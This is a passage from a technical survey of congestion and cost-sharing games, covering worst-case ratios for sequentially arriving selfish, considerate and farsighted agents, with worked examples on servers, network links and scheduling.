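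*The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2022) shows that the worst ratio for one-round walks is the same whether each agent uses a single resource or needs several at once, such as a route of many links or a search tool together with a database. This holds whenever multiplying an allowed cost function by a constant gives another allowed one. Agents that only pick a server can therefore reach a ratio arbitrarily close to 4.24.

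Differences in which servers the agents can use matter much more. If equal agents can all use every server, no incumbent gains by moving after an arrival, as explained in the previous section, so a one-round walk always ends in a stable state. The one-round ratio therefore can't exceed the price of anarchy, which is 4/3 in such games with linear costs. An operator who can get only a few incumbents to choose again should probably start with the ones that have the most alternatives.

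### Considerate newcomers can do worse

If each newcomer minimises the rise in everyone's total cost instead of its own cost, the worst case is, surprisingly, higher: 17/3, or about 5.67, compared with 4.24 for selfish newcomers. The upper bound was already known, and Caragiannis and colleagues use what they call a "rather counterintuitive construction" to show that it is exact.

On a server where each of $x$ users waits $ax$, a newcomer that joins $k$ incumbents waits $a(k+1)$. It raises the total wait by $a(2k+1)$, because each incumbent also waits $a$ longer. A considerate newcomer is therefore more willing than a selfish one to choose a slow, empty server over a fast, busy one. This spares the incumbents but can hurt a later agent that can only use the slow server.

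Suppose everyone on a fast server waits 1 second for each user on it, and everyone on a slow server waits 2.5 seconds for each user. One incumbent is on the fast server, and a newcomer can use either. A selfish newcomer joins the fast server, where it waits 2 seconds instead of 2.5, and the total wait is 4 seconds. A considerate newcomer takes the slow server because that adds 2.5 seconds to the total instead of 3, and the total wait is 3.5 seconds.

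Then another agent arrives that can use only the slow server. If the first newcomer was selfish, the new agent has the slow server to itself and the total is 6.5, the lowest possible. If the first newcomer was considerate, the two agents on the slow server wait 5 seconds each and the total is 11. The considerate choice was better until the last agent came, but it took account of only the agents already there. Newcomers that anticipate later arrivals need a different model, which a later section describes.

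The ranking changes when agents differ in size, so that a large agent adds more load than a small one and its wait counts for more in the total. The worst case is then $4+2\sqrt3$, or 7.46, for selfish newcomers and $3+2\sqrt2$, or 5.83, for considerate ones. The following figures are for linear costs when each agent uses one server:

| Agents and servers | Worst stable state | Selfish newcomers | Considerate newcomers |
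|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents, different servers | 2.5 | 4.24 | 5.67 |
| Equal agents, identical servers | 2.01 | 4 to 4.06 | 4 to 4.06 |
| Agents of different sizes, different servers | 2.62 | 7.46 | 5.83 |

On identical servers, equal agents make the same choices under both rules, since the least busy server is best by either measure.

The sources disagree about the figure for selfish agents of different sizes. Klimm, Schmand and Tönnis (2019), in *The Online Best Reply Algorithm for Resource Allocation Problems*, give 5.83 for these agents as well. They take the upper bound from earlier work that, as they note, defines an agent's cost differently. With linear costs, that definition makes an agent's cost proportional to the rise in the total cost, so the agents in the earlier work are in effect considerate. The general formula in Klimm and colleagues' paper gives 7.46 for linear costs,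 which Bilò and Vinci report as the exact figure.

Most of the loss seems to come from making permanent choices too early, not from selfishness. *Improved Online Load Balancing in the Two-Norm* (Borst and Kashaev, 2025) considers a planner who assigns every job and wants to minimise the sum of the squared loads, but has to place each job for good before seeing the next. A job's size may differ from machine to machine. Without randomisation, the planner can do no better than the considerate rule, with its ratio of 5.83. With randomisation, the best known method gets slightly below 5, and no method can get below 4, even if it may split jobs between machines. A planner who controls every assignment but can't foresee later jobs therefore faces losses of the same order as selfish newcomers do.

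### Steeper costs

The gap between stable states and one-round walks grows quickly when costs rise faster than linearly. For equal agents, the figures are:

| Cost per user grows with | Worst stable state | One-round walk, selfish newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| the load | 2.5 | 4.24 |
| the square of the load | 9.58 | between 27 and 37.6 |
| the cube of the load | 41.5 | between 256 and 527.3 |

The upper limits for squares and cubes are from Bilò. The lower limits follow from a result Klimm and colleagues cite, that the ratio is at least $(d+1)^{d+1}$ when costs are polynomials of degree $d$. They prove the first upper bound that holds for equal agents at every degree, which is roughly $(1.523d)^{d+1}$ when $d$ is large. For agents of different sizes, the ratio is about $(1.77d)^{d+1}$.

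The reason is again that an agent's cost on arrival differs from its cost at the end. If the cost per user grows like $x^d$, the users of a busy resource faced, on average, only about $1/(d+1)$ of their final cost when they arrived. An early agent can see a cost of almost zero and have no sign of how high it will rise.

Costs that rise steeply with load are common in practice. According to Klimm and colleagues, a standard model of road traffic uses polynomials of degree up to 4. For a continuous flow of drivers and costs of this degree, the formulas in Vinci give a price of anarchy of about 2.15 and a one-round ratio of 3,125. Drivers can choose a new route the next day, so the one-round ratio applies only to vehicles that choose a route once and keep it. Fixed tolls based on each road's load in the optimum would lower the limit on this ratio to 625, and tolls that vary with the current load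 would lower it to 120. Setting these tolls requires knowing the optimum or having a good estimate of it.

If social cost is defined as the cost of the worst-off agent instead of the sum, the ratio grows with the number of agents $n$ even when costs are linear. Flammini reports growth in proportion to $n^{3/4}$ for one-round walks, compared with $\sqrt n$ for the worst stable state. With 10,000 agents, these are 1,000 and 100, up to constant factors. Some late arrivals can therefore have very high costs even when the total looks acceptable.

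All these bounds also assume that the system started empty and that the incumbents chose their places by best response. Klimm and colleagues cite a result showing that when agents start in a bad arrangement and each choose again once, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of agents, even with linear costs. A platform that assigned its first users arbitrarily therefore can't rely on the 4.24 bound.

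### Worst orders and typical ones

A competitive ratio of 4.24 guarantees that no arrival order can make the total cost more than 4.24 times the optimum, provided that costs are linear, the agents are equal and each plays a best response on arrival. Most systems will probably do much better. In the two-server example, the worst order produces a total cost of 1.6 times the optimum, but if the two agents are equally likely to arrive first, the expected total is 3.25, or 1.3 times the optimum.

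The games that approach the bounds are also very contrived. In the construction for the 17/3 bound, the servers form a tree in which speeds change by fixed factors from level to level. The agents arrive from the leaves towards the root, and each is indifferent between two servers and picks the wrong one. Tiny changes in speed would turn these ties into real preferences, so the construction doesn't depend on them. The size of the tree is a bigger obstacle, since by the formulas in the proof, a tree of ten levels needs about 1.6 million servers and reaches a ratio of only about 5.2.

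Molinaro (2016), in *Online and Random-order Load Balancing Simultaneously*, lets an opponent choose the jobs but shuffles their order. Each job adds at most 1 to the load of any of $m$ servers, and the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared loads. The jobs follow the considerate rule with one change: halfway through, the rule starts afresh as if all the servers were empty. The restart makes the proof easier, because the loads that the rule looks at then depend on fewer than half of the jobs, and the next job is still close to a random draw. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the expected result is at most

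$$(1+4\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{OPT} + \frac{7\sqrt m}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term does not depend on the number of jobs, so it matters less as the load grows. For a million jobs of size 1 on ten servers, the best choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a result within 3.4% of the optimum, which is an even spread. No rule can give this kind of guarantee when jobs arrive in the worst order. But Molinaro's theorem covers considerate newcomers with a restart and does not automatically extend to selfish ones.

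Random order doesn't help in every game, either. In another of Molinaro's examples, $m$ jobs arrive at $m$ servers, and the aim is to keep the load on the busiest server low. Each job can either put a load of 1 on a server reserved for it or put slightly less than 1 on every server. Spreading always raises the maximum load by slightly less than using the reserved server does, so every job spreads, whatever the order. The busiest server ends up with a load of almost $m$, when it would have been 1 if every job had used its reserved server.

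Real arrival orders are unlikely to be either random or the worst possible, because nobody arranges them to do harm but they may still follow a pattern. If general-purpose assistants that can use almost any provider arrive before specialised agents tied to one provider, the order resembles the bad ones above. If the specialised agents arrive first, the general-purpose assistants can work around them.

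## Shared costs: how the timing of arrivals, departures and adjustments decides the outcome

When agents split the cost of a resource, each newcomer lowers the share paid by the agents already using it. But newcomers that go elsewhere make other resources cheaper too, so an incumbent may later find that a different choice would cost it less. The lasting harm comes when agents gather on an expensive resource and any agent that left by itself would pay more. Whether they gather there depends on when agents arrive, adjust and leave.

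### One root, many paths

*Non-Cooperative Multicast and Facility Location Games* (Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues, 2006) studies a network of places joined by links, each with a fixed cost. One place is the root, such as a data source that every agent needs. Each agent sits at some place and picks a path to the root. The users of a link split its cost equally, so the social cost is the total cost of the links in use. The optimum is the cheapest set of links that connects every agent to the root.

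In the earlier example of an expensive and a cheap link, agents that enter an empty network one at a time never reach the bad stable state, because the first takes the cheap link and the rest follow. Chekuri and colleagues therefore split the process into two phases. In the first, all agents arrive in the worst possible order, and each chooses a best response. In the second, they adjust their choices until the state is stable.

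This process can still end at almost twice the optimal cost, as an example from Chekuri and colleagues shows. A small version has 50 agents, ten at each of five places. A link that costs 1 joins place U directly to the root. A second route leads from the root through A, B and C to D, over links that cost 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A link that costs 0.1 joins D and U.

Suppose the agents at U arrive first and take their direct link. The agents at A arrive next, and the first of them pays 0.50 on its link to the root rather than 0.69 through D and U. The groups at B, C and D follow in turn, and each extends the second route by one link because that is cheaper than going through U. Even at D, which is next to U, the first agent pays 0.16 along the second route rather than 0.19 through U. The agents end up using both routes in full, at a total cost of 2, while the optimum is 1.1, with everyone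 on the second route and the agents at U joining it through D.

No agent here gains by moving, unlike in the previous section's two-server example, where a single later move corrected the poor outcome. An agent at U pays 0.10 now. Switching would cost it 0.10 for the link to D, plus a share of the second route. But if the agents at D arrive first, they take the second route, everyone else joins them, and the total is 1.1. *Multicast Network Design Game on a Ring* (2015) proposes studying the best arrival order as well as the worst, which makes sense for an operator that can decide who enters first.

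Chekuri and colleagues place many such routes side by side to construct stable states that cost on the order of $\log n/\log\log n$ times the optimum for $n$ agents. Their upper bounds are much higher, on the order of $\sqrt n\,\log n$ after the arrivals and $\sqrt n\,\log^2 n$ after the adjustments.

### Following an earlier agent

Charikar, Karloff and colleagues, in *Online Multicast with Egalitarian Cost Sharing*, lower these limits to order $\log^2 n$ after the arrivals and $\log^3 n$ after the adjustments. Their proof starts from an inequality that Chekuri's group had already used, which holds because a newcomer can always go to an earlier agent's location and follow that agent's path to the root.

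Let $s(i)$ be what agent $i$ pays on arrival, and let $b(i)$ be the full cost of the links on its path that nobody used before. Let $d(i,j)$ be the cost of the cheapest connection between the places of $i$ and $j$. If $j$ arrives after $i$, then

$$s(j) \;\le\; d(i,j) + s(i) - \frac{b(i)}{2}.$$

Agent $j$ can pay at most $d(i,j)$ to reach $i$ and then follow $i$'s path. Agent $j$ pays at most half of what $i$ paid for the links that $i$ was the first to use, because at least two agents now share them. It pays no more than $i$ did for the rest of the path, because links only gain users during the arrival phase. So an agent that had to open many new links makes the path cheaper for those who arrive nearby later.

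To see what this gives, apply the inequality to each agent and the one that arrived just before it, and treat the root as agent 0, which pays nothing. When we add up the results, most terms cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_i b(i) \;\le\; 2\sum_i d(i-1,i).$$

The left side is the cost of the whole network. Suppose the agents arrive in the order that someone walking around the optimal network would meet them. The walk uses each link twice, so the distances add up to at most twice the optimum, and the network costs at most four times the optimum.

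The proof is harder when consecutive arrivals can be far apart, because it has to compare each newcomer with an older agent nearby instead of with the previous arrival. Several newcomers may then be compared with the same older agent, whose payment counts once for each of them, so the terms no longer cancel. Charikar and colleagues choose the comparisons so that this sharing is rare, but the distances between compared agents are then longer. They also use the fact that the payments on arrival total at most $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ times the cost of the network. The two logarithms come from these two steps.

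This result describes how the cost relative to the optimum grows with the number of agents, and its constants are large. By the formula in the proof, a million agents could build a network that costs about 19,000 times the optimum. Below about 9,000 agents, the formula is weaker than the obvious limit of $n$ times the optimum, which holds because no newcomer pays more than the cost of the whole optimal network.

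The third logarithm comes from the adjustments. The potential of any state lies between the cost of its network and $H(n)$ times that cost, and adjustments only lower the potential. Adjustments can therefore multiply the cost by at most $H(n)$, which is about 7.5 for a thousand agents. They sometimes raise the total cost, as in the earlier example where agents left a shared link one by one for private links.

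In the other direction, Charikar and colleagues build on a classic result by Makoto Imase and Bernard Waxman about connecting places one at a time to show that the ratio can reach order $\log n$ in both phases. Suppose a large group of agents can reach the root by two routes that cost 1 each, one through X and one through Y, and they pick the route through X. Another large group then arrives at Y and has to open half of the other route, for 0.5. The total is 1.5, although everyone could have used the route through Y for 1. If each half of a route again offers two equal alternatives, the same thing can happen within it, and every further level of halving adds another 0.5. No agent switches afterwards, because each one splits the cost of its links with a large group and so pays very little for them.

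All these limits depend on the agents having a common root. Charikar and colleagues also consider agents that each need to connect their own pair of places. In a network of 100 places, there could be a link between every two places, with each link costing about 1 but no two costing exactly the same. One agent arrives for each pair, in order from the most expensive direct link to the cheapest. Each newcomer could make a detour over two links that already have one user each and pay half the cost of each, but both cost slightly more than its own direct link, so the direct link is cheaper. The 4,950 agents therefore open 4,950 links when 99 would connect everything, and the total cost is about 50 times the optimum. This state is unstable because the early agents could now save by making detours over the cheaper links that opened later, but if they can't adjust, the whole loss remains.

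Agents usually adjust while others are still arriving. The key inequality can then fail, because the path that a newcomer would follow may have lost users since the earlier agent chose it. Charikar and colleagues could prove a bound for this case only when agents arrive in random order. The expected cost is then at most the optimum times $\sqrt n$ and a power of $\log n$, even if an opponent decides when the incumbents adjust. They conjecture that a power of $\log n$ is enough without the $\sqrt n$, even in the worst arrival order.

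### Temporary agents that make a path look cheap

Departures add a different danger. Suppose a chain of ten links, each costing 1, leads from the root past nine stops to a place U, which also has a direct link to the root costing 1.5. Ten agents arrive at each stop, starting with the stop nearest the root, and then ten arrive at U. The first agent at U takes the chain because it would pay 1.27 there (1 for the last link and 0.27 for its shares of the other nine), compared with 1.5 for the direct link. The other nine agents at U also take the chain.

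Now the 90 agents at the stops leave. The ten at U pay 1 each, and none of them would gain by switching alone to the direct link, which costs 1.5. Together they keep paying 10 for the chain, although the direct link would serve them all for 1.5. If the chain is longer and the number of agents at U is increased to match, the ratio between these two costs grows in proportion to the number of agents that stay.

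No order of adjustments could have prevented this, because the state was stable after each group arrived. Chawla and colleagues therefore use a more lenient benchmark, the cheapest network that connects every place that has ever had an agent. By this measure the chain is optimal, because agents at the stops once needed it. The benchmark is a fair test of how well someone managed the process, but the owners of the ten remaining agents would probably prefer the stricter one.

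Arrivals and departures can lead to high costs even by the lenient measure. Chawla and colleagues construct sequences of arrivals and departures that end in a stable state costing on the order of $n^{1/3}$ times the benchmark, where $n$ is now the number of places. They describe this as the first proof that agents starting from an empty network can reach a stable state this bad.

A mid-sized version of the construction has 1,101 places. A hundred are end places, each with a private route to the root made of eleven links that cost 1 each. At each of ten stages, the routes form bundles of ten, and an agent can cross to another route in the same bundle over a link that costs 0.1. The bundles change from stage to stage, so an agent can't use a neighbour's link for one stage and then cross directly back to its own route.

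Without any tricks, the agents would share. Once one end place in a bundle has an agent, an agent arriving at another would pay 11 on its own route and only 5.6 by crossing over and splitting the neighbour's route. The construction prevents this as follows:

1. A hundred temporary agents arrive at each of the ten stops on one private route, starting nearest the root. Each finds it cheapest to use that route.
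2. A permanent agent arrives at the end of the route. It pays 1 for the last link and about 0.03 for its shares of the other ten, so about 1.03 in all. Any other path would cost it at least 1.10.
3. The temporary agents leave, and the same thing happens on the next route.

After one pass, each end place has one permanent agent, which pays the full 11 for its route. After nine more passes, each end place has ten agents, and each agent pays 1.10, a tenth of the cost of its route. Switching to another route would cost an agent 0.10 for a crossing plus a 1/11 share of each of eleven links, for a total of 1.10. No agent gains by switching, so the state is stable. The agents pay 1,100 in total, while a network that reaches all 1,101 places costs less than 300.

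The damage in this version reaches a factor of a little under 4 after about two million arrivals and departures. With a million places, it reaches a factor of about 34. Such a sequence is unlikely to happen by accident, but pilot projects, free trials and load tests do put temporary users on shared resources, and the chain shows that a single badly timed pilot can leave the remaining agents with an expensive resource.

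The construction also works only if incumbents never adjust along the way. If they could, an agent alone on its route would switch to a neighbour's route as soon as it had a neighbour, cutting its cost from 11 to 5.6. The result doesn't refute the conjecture by Charikar's group, because the construction depends on departures and the conjecture concerns only arrivals and adjustments.

### Restoring stability after every batch

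Chawla and colleagues prove a much better limit for a process with a coordinator. Agents still arrive and leave in batches that an opponent may choose, and all the newcomers in a batch respond to the state just before the batch. The coordinator then has agents adjust until the state is stable before the next batch comes. Every stable state reached this way costs at most on the order of $\log n$ times the benchmark.

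The reason is easiest to see with two agents that are a distance $d$ apart, each with sole use of a link to the root. The links cost $L_1$ and $L_2$. The first agent gains by joining the second unless $L_1 \le d + L_2/2$, and the second gains by joining the first unless $L_2 \le d + L_1/2$. If neither gains, we can add the two conditions and get

$$L_1 + L_2 \le 4d.$$

Two agents close together therefore can't both keep long links of their own. If they are 1 apart and each long link costs 5, an agent that switches to sharing the other's link pays 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 instead of 5.

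This works only while the links have few users. With ten agents on each link, everyone pays 0.50, and an agent that moved would pay 1 + 5/11, or about 1.45, so no agent moves and both links stay in use permanently. Adjusting after every batch lets a newcomer leave an unnecessary link while it is still the only agent paying for it.

The proof sorts the links into classes by length, so that lengths within a class differ by at most a factor of two. The coordinator's moves ensure that long links start from places far apart. Any network that reaches all those places has to cover the distances between them, so each class costs at most a constant times the benchmark. About $\log_2 n$ classes matter, since the links in the others are too short to add much to the total cost.

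The coordinator must be able to hold back the next batch and choose which agent moves and where. It must also know every agent's path and the cost of connecting any two places that have appeared so far, but it doesn't need to know who will arrive later. It often sends an agent to the nearest place where the agent would gain something, even if the agent could gain more elsewhere. When one agent switches, the agents whose paths run through its place follow it one at a time. Every move lowers the cost of the agent that makes it, so the coordinator never has to force anyone.

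The theorem does not cover agents that adjust in an arbitrary order between batches. It guarantees that the adjustments end, but gives no useful limit on how many a batch may need.

The two theorems don't determine how much a coordinator helps in systems of ordinary size. The constants in the proof put the coordinator's limit at roughly $32\log_2 n$, or about 350 for the network with 1,101 places, where the harmful sequence did less than fourfold damage. With these constants, the harmful sequence becomes worse than the coordinator's limit only at tens of billions of places, though the constants are probably very loose. The two-agent calculation is a better reason to expect coordination to help in a small system, because it holds at any size.

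### Who should adjust next

A coordinator may have less power than this and decide only whose turn it is, while each agent picks its own best response. Feldman and colleagues measure how well a rule for choosing the next agent performs. For each starting state, they divide the cost of the worst stable state the rule can lead to by the cost of the best stable state any order could reach. The rule's inefficiency is the largest of these ratios, which is at least 1 and at most the price of anarchy.

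Suppose ten agents need to get from one point to another, and three links connect the two points. One agent is alone on a link that costs 100. The other nine share a link that costs 99, so each pays 11. The third link costs 10 and has no users.

With $n$ agents and suitable costs, letting the agent with the highest cost move first can make the total cost almost $n$ times what it would be under the best order. With ten agents, the one with the highest cost would pay 10 on the empty link but 9.90 if it joined the other nine, so it joins them. All ten now pay 9.90, for a total of 99, and none gains by moving to the empty link. If one of the nine moves first instead, it takes the empty link, because 10 is less than the 11 it currently pays. Everyone else then follows, and the total is 10.

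When all agents share both endpoints, Feldman and colleagues prove that the best rule is to pick the agent whose best response is the path with the lowest total cost. In the example, that is one of the nine agents. The first mover's path was already the best available, and the move lowers its cost further, so every agent that moves later chooses it too. The first move therefore determines the final state, and the rule ensures that this state has the lowest total cost of those that can be reached.

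The cheapest-path rule can lead to poor outcomes when agents need different things. Feldman and colleagues consider a route of several sections in a row, each with a choice of parallel links, where some agents travel the whole route and others only one section. In their example with ten sections and 522 agents, the rule can end in a state that costs 512 times as much as the best reachable one. The agents that need only one section have cheap paths, so they go first, and each draws the others onto an expensive link in its section. If all agents start from the same place, a coordinator that knows the whole state can quickly compute the best order on such a route. When the network can have any shape, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

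If agents differ in size and larger ones pay proportionally larger shares, the cheapest-path rule can do worse than the best order by a factor that grows linearly with $n$, even when all agents share both endpoints and are almost the same size.

Feldman and colleagues also study jobs of different sizes on identical machines, where the social cost is the load on the busiest machine. They consider local rules, which compare two jobs using only their sizes, their machines and the load on each machine. No local rule has an inefficiency below the price of anarchy, which is $2m/(m+1)$ for $m$ machines.

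The proof uses two starting states that no local rule can distinguish. Each machine has the same load in both states, and a large job and a small job on different machines would each gain by moving. In the first state, the lightest machine holds only tiny jobs. The large job should move there first, because the tiny jobs will then spread out over the other machines. In the second state, the lightest machine holds one big job, and the tiny jobs are on the small job's machine. The small job should move first, because its old machine then becomes the lightest, and the large job moves there and causes the tiny jobs to leave. A local rule must make the same choice in both states, so it is wrong in one of them.

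This failure matters less than the ones in cost sharing. With ten machines, the price of anarchy is 1.82, so even the worst order leaves the busiest machine with less than twice the necessary load.

A local rule can be optimal for some resources that combine crowding with cost sharing. Suppose each machine costs 1,000 to run, split equally among its jobs, and each job also bears a cost of 1 for every job on its machine. A job's cost is lowest when its machine has about 32 jobs. At the start, one machine has 1,000 jobs and ten others have ten each.

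If the jobs on the small machines move first, they can gather on one machine, leaving two machines with 550 jobs each, at a cost of about 552 per job. If the jobs on the crowded machine move first, all eleven machines stay in use with 100 jobs each, at 110 per job. Feldman and colleagues prove that it is always optimal to move a job from the fullest machine if that machine has at least the ideal number of jobs and its jobs would gain by moving, and otherwise to move one from the emptiest machine. The crowded machine's jobs have the highest cost at the start, so highest-cost-first would make the right first move here, although it made the wrong one in the three-link example.

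### Rolling agents out in stages

An operator that adds its agents in batches already has the control over timing that Chawla and colleagues say a coordinator needs. A pause between batches helps only if the agents already deployed use it to choose again at current prices. The pauses after the early batches are probably the most valuable, because expensive resources have few users then and one agent can still gain by leaving. A coordinator that takes over later may be unable to change the outcome, as with the ten agents stuck on the expensive link in the earlier example.

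The operator can also plan where the first agents go. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that if the agents start on a planned network, adjustments can raise its cost by a factor of at most $H(n)$. For a thousand agents this is about 7.5, far lower than any of the limits for unplanned arrivals. This limit covers only adjustments, so the operator would need to recheck the plan when agents join or leave.

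Agents that join a resource during a pilot respond to a price that the pilot's users have lowered by sharing the cost. When the pilot ends, these agents may stay on the resource even if they can choose again one at a time. In the chain example, the ten agents at U would have to move to the direct link together, after which each would pay 0.15 instead of 1. It would be simpler to quote newcomers the price they would pay without the temporary users. The first agent at U would then have compared 10 for the chain with 1.5 for the direct link, and chosen the direct link.

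If the agents are interchangeable, the operator can let the one with the cheapest destination move first. If they differ in size or needs, no simple priority rule is safe, and it is better to simulate several orders before choosing one.

Much of this isn't possible when the agents belong to different companies that launch and retire them on their own schedules. No one can then hold back the next batch. A platform that hosts all the agents could do part of the coordinator's job by admitting new ones only on set dates and asking the existing agents to choose again in between.

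## Newcomers that anticipate those who come after them

Even when no coordinator controls the timing, an agent can take later arrivals into account. The newcomers considered so far were myopic, and each compared its costs at the moment it arrived. In subgame-perfect play, the opposite extreme, each agent still chooses only once, but it first works out how all later agents would respond to each of its options, assuming they reason the same way.

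Agents can anticipate their successors by backward induction. The last agent has no successors, so it plays a best response to the agents already there. Knowing this, the second-to-last agent can calculate how well each of its options will turn out once the last agent has joined. The agent before it can then do the same, and so on back to the first.

### A private machine or a shared one

Suppose ten agents arrive one at a time. Each can use a private machine that costs 1 or join a shared machine that costs 1.10, split equally among its users. A myopic first agent chooses a private machine because it is cheaper than using the shared one alone. Each later agent also finds the shared machine empty and does the same, so the total cost is 10, or $n$ for $n$ agents. Letting agents switch later doesn't help, because an agent that moved to the shared machine alone would pay 1.10.

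Backward induction gives a different result:

1. The tenth agent joins the shared machine if anyone is on it, because it would pay at most 0.55 there. If the machine is empty, it goes private.
2. The ninth agent knows that the tenth will follow it onto the shared machine. It would therefore pay at most 0.55 there, so it joins whatever the earlier agents did.
3. The eighth agent can count on the ninth and tenth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

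All ten agents share, and each pays 0.11. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *The Curse of Simultaneity*, proposed measuring outcomes of this kind by the sequential price of anarchy,

$$\text{SPoA} = \max_{s}\frac{SC(s)}{\min_{s'} SC(s')},$$

where $s$ runs over every state that subgame-perfect play can lead to, in any arrival order. These states need not be stable, since an agent may regret its choice once everyone has moved.

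For agents that each pick one machine and split its cost, Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most $H(n)$, the same sum that bounds the price of stability, whereas the price of anarchy is $n$. The proof also gives a quick method for finding the outcome. The method first calculates, for each machine, the share its users would pay if every agent that can use it did. All the agents that can use the machine with the lowest share will choose it, since nothing else could ever cost them less. The method then removes those agents and repeats the calculation for the rest. It doesn't use the arrival order, so the order doesn't affect the outcome and the agents don't need to know it.

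Foresight doesn't improve on this bound in general. In the earlier example, three agents abandon a shared link for private ones costing 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Farsighted agents never join the shared link, but they pay the same total of 1.83.

The result also requires that no agent is ever indifferent between two machines. Paes Leme and colleagues state that the bound holds even with such ties, but Bilò, Flammini and colleagues found in *Some Anomalies of Farsighted Strategic Behavior* (2015) that with ties the ratio can be at least $(n+1)/2$. For a thousand agents, that is about 500 instead of 7.5. When agents may need several resources at once, the ratio can reach at least $n + 1 - H(n)$, which is almost as bad as the worst stable state.

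In an example from *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018), three agents choose in turn between two identical machines. An agent's cost is 2 if it is alone on a machine and 1 if it shares. If the third agent always follows the second, the second's cost is 1 on either machine, so it may as well avoid the first agent. That leaves the first agent alone with a cost of 2, which it can foresee but can't prevent.

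### Steering the agents that come later

The benefits are less clear when agents crowd each other. In one scheduling problem, jobs run faster on some machines than on others, each job waits for the total running time of all jobs on its machine, and social cost is the time on the busiest machine. Suppose two jobs each take 1 second on their own machine and 100 on the other's. If each is on the other's machine, both wait 100 seconds, and neither gains by moving because it would then wait 101. Replacing 100 with a larger number makes this stable state worse without limit, so the price of anarchy is unbounded. Farsighted jobs avoid this state because whichever goes first takes its fast machine.

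Paes Leme and colleagues proved that the sequential price of anarchy for $n$ jobs on $m$ machines is at most on the order of $m\,2^n$, and gave cases where it is $n$. Bilò, Flammini and colleagues lowered the upper bound to $2^n$ and found cases where the ratio grows exponentially in $\sqrt n$.

Even with two machines, foresight can produce strange results. Giessler, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2016), in *Sequential Solutions in Machine Scheduling Games*, disproved a conjecture that the ratio for two machines never exceeds 3. In essence, their smallest example has these running times, in seconds:

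| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Machine B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best schedule puts jobs 2, 3 and 4 on A and the others on B, so nobody waits more than 1 second. If the jobs are myopic, the busiest machine takes 1 or 2 seconds, depending on how job 4 breaks a tie. If they are farsighted, jobs 1 and 3 can end up on A and the rest on B, where they wait 3 and 4 seconds.

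To see why, suppose jobs 1, 2 and 3 all take the machines where they need no time. Job 4 can then take B and push job 5 onto A, which makes job 3 wait 2 seconds. Job 3 would wait no longer than that on B, and by going there it pushes the last two jobs onto A, so job 2 waits 3 seconds. Job 2 would also wait 3 seconds on B, but if it goes there, job 1 has to wait 3 seconds too. Job 1 therefore loses nothing by taking 3 seconds on A from the start. Every step involves a tie with these round numbers, but Giessler and colleagues show that tiny changes to the running times turn the ties into strict preferences. The ratio grows at least in proportion to the number of jobs, though the proof of this uses ties.

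An authority that decides which job chooses next, based on the choices already made, can always lead farsighted jobs on two machines to an optimal schedule. With three machines, Giessler and colleagues give a case where the authority can't get below 1.5 times the optimum.

Cut games allow a cleaner comparison with myopic play. In these games, each agent joins one of two groups and gains value for each rival in the other group, with some rivals counting more than others. A myopic newcomer joins the group that separates it from at least half of its incumbent rivals, measured by value, so the agents together achieve at least half of the total possible value. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that farsighted newcomers achieve at least a quarter. Bilò, Flammini and colleagues find that the exact worst case is a third, so foresight weakens the guarantee in cut games.

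### The metro and the bike

Groenland and Schäfer illustrate the trouble with ties with an example of two agents travelling to the same place. The metro takes 6 minutes. The alternative is a single bike, which takes 3 minutes with one rider or 5 with two, and then a walk, which takes 1 minute by the short route or 2 by the scenic one.

Once the first agent has taken the bike, the second needs 6 minutes whether it takes the metro or shares the bike. Suppose the second agent takes the metro if the first plans the long walk, and the bike otherwise. The first agent would then need 5 minutes with the long walk and 6 with the short walk or the metro, so it chooses the long walk, although its only aim is to arrive quickly.

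This outcome is unstable because, with the second agent on the metro, the first could switch to the short walk and arrive in 4 minutes. The two trips take 11 minutes in total, when 10 would have been enough. Still, the first agent was right to look ahead, because a myopic agent facing the same partner would have taken the short walk and needed 6 minutes.

The oddity disappears without the tie. If the metro took 5.9 minutes, the second agent would always take it once the bike was taken, and if it took 6.1, the second agent would always share the bike. Either way, the first agent's best choice is the short walk.

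Groenland and Schäfer prove a general version of this for simple networks, where all agents share a start and destination and the routes run side by side, possibly with single links added before or after them. Farsighted agents on these networks always reach a stable state if there are no ties. They may not when ties occur, but the worst-off agent still does no worse than it would under the best possible plan for that agent.

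### Looking only a few arrivals ahead

Most agents probably have some foresight, but not full foresight. Groenland and Schäfer cite experiments in which people reason backwards over only a few steps. In their $k$-lookahead model, each newcomer works out subgame-perfect play for itself and the next $k-1$ agents, as if nobody would come after them. It makes its own choice accordingly, and the next newcomer starts the calculation afresh. With $k=1$ the agents are myopic, and with $k=n$ they have full foresight.

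In the private-or-shared example, $k=2$ is enough because one follower lowers each agent's cost for the shared machine to 0.55. If the shared machine cost 4.50 in total, the agents would need $k=5$.

More lookahead doesn't change the total on the simple networks without ties, where every $k$ leads to the same stable loads, but it can change who gets the best place. Suppose three agents choose between server A, where everyone waits as many seconds as there are users on it, and server B, where everyone waits half a second longer than they would on A with the same number of users. Two agents always end up on A, waiting 2 seconds each, and one on B, waiting 1.5. A first agent with $k=1$ or $k=2$ takes A because it looks faster. With $k=3$, it takes B because it can see that B will end up faster.

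When agents share costs and all have the same options, more lookahead can lower their costs considerably. Suppose ten agents choose between a service with a fixed fee of 2 plus 3 per agent and one with a fixed fee of 13 plus 1 per agent, and users of each service split its fixed fee equally. The first service is cheaper for five or fewer users, so agents with lookahead $k \le 5$ all choose it and pay 3.20 each. With $k \ge 6$, they all choose the second and pay 2.30 each. Groenland and Schäfer prove that for costs of this form, without ties, more lookahead never raises the total cost.

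A moderate amount of lookahead can be worse than none if costs have another form. In an adaptation of one of their examples, ten agents choose between a machine that costs 10, split equally, and a machine that costs 11 for a lone user but 2 each when shared. Myopic agents compare 10 with 11, choose the first machine and pay 1 each. Agents with $k$ between 2 and 4 expect to pay at least 2.50 on the first machine, so they all choose the second and pay 2 each. Agents that look further ahead choose the first machine, as myopic agents do.

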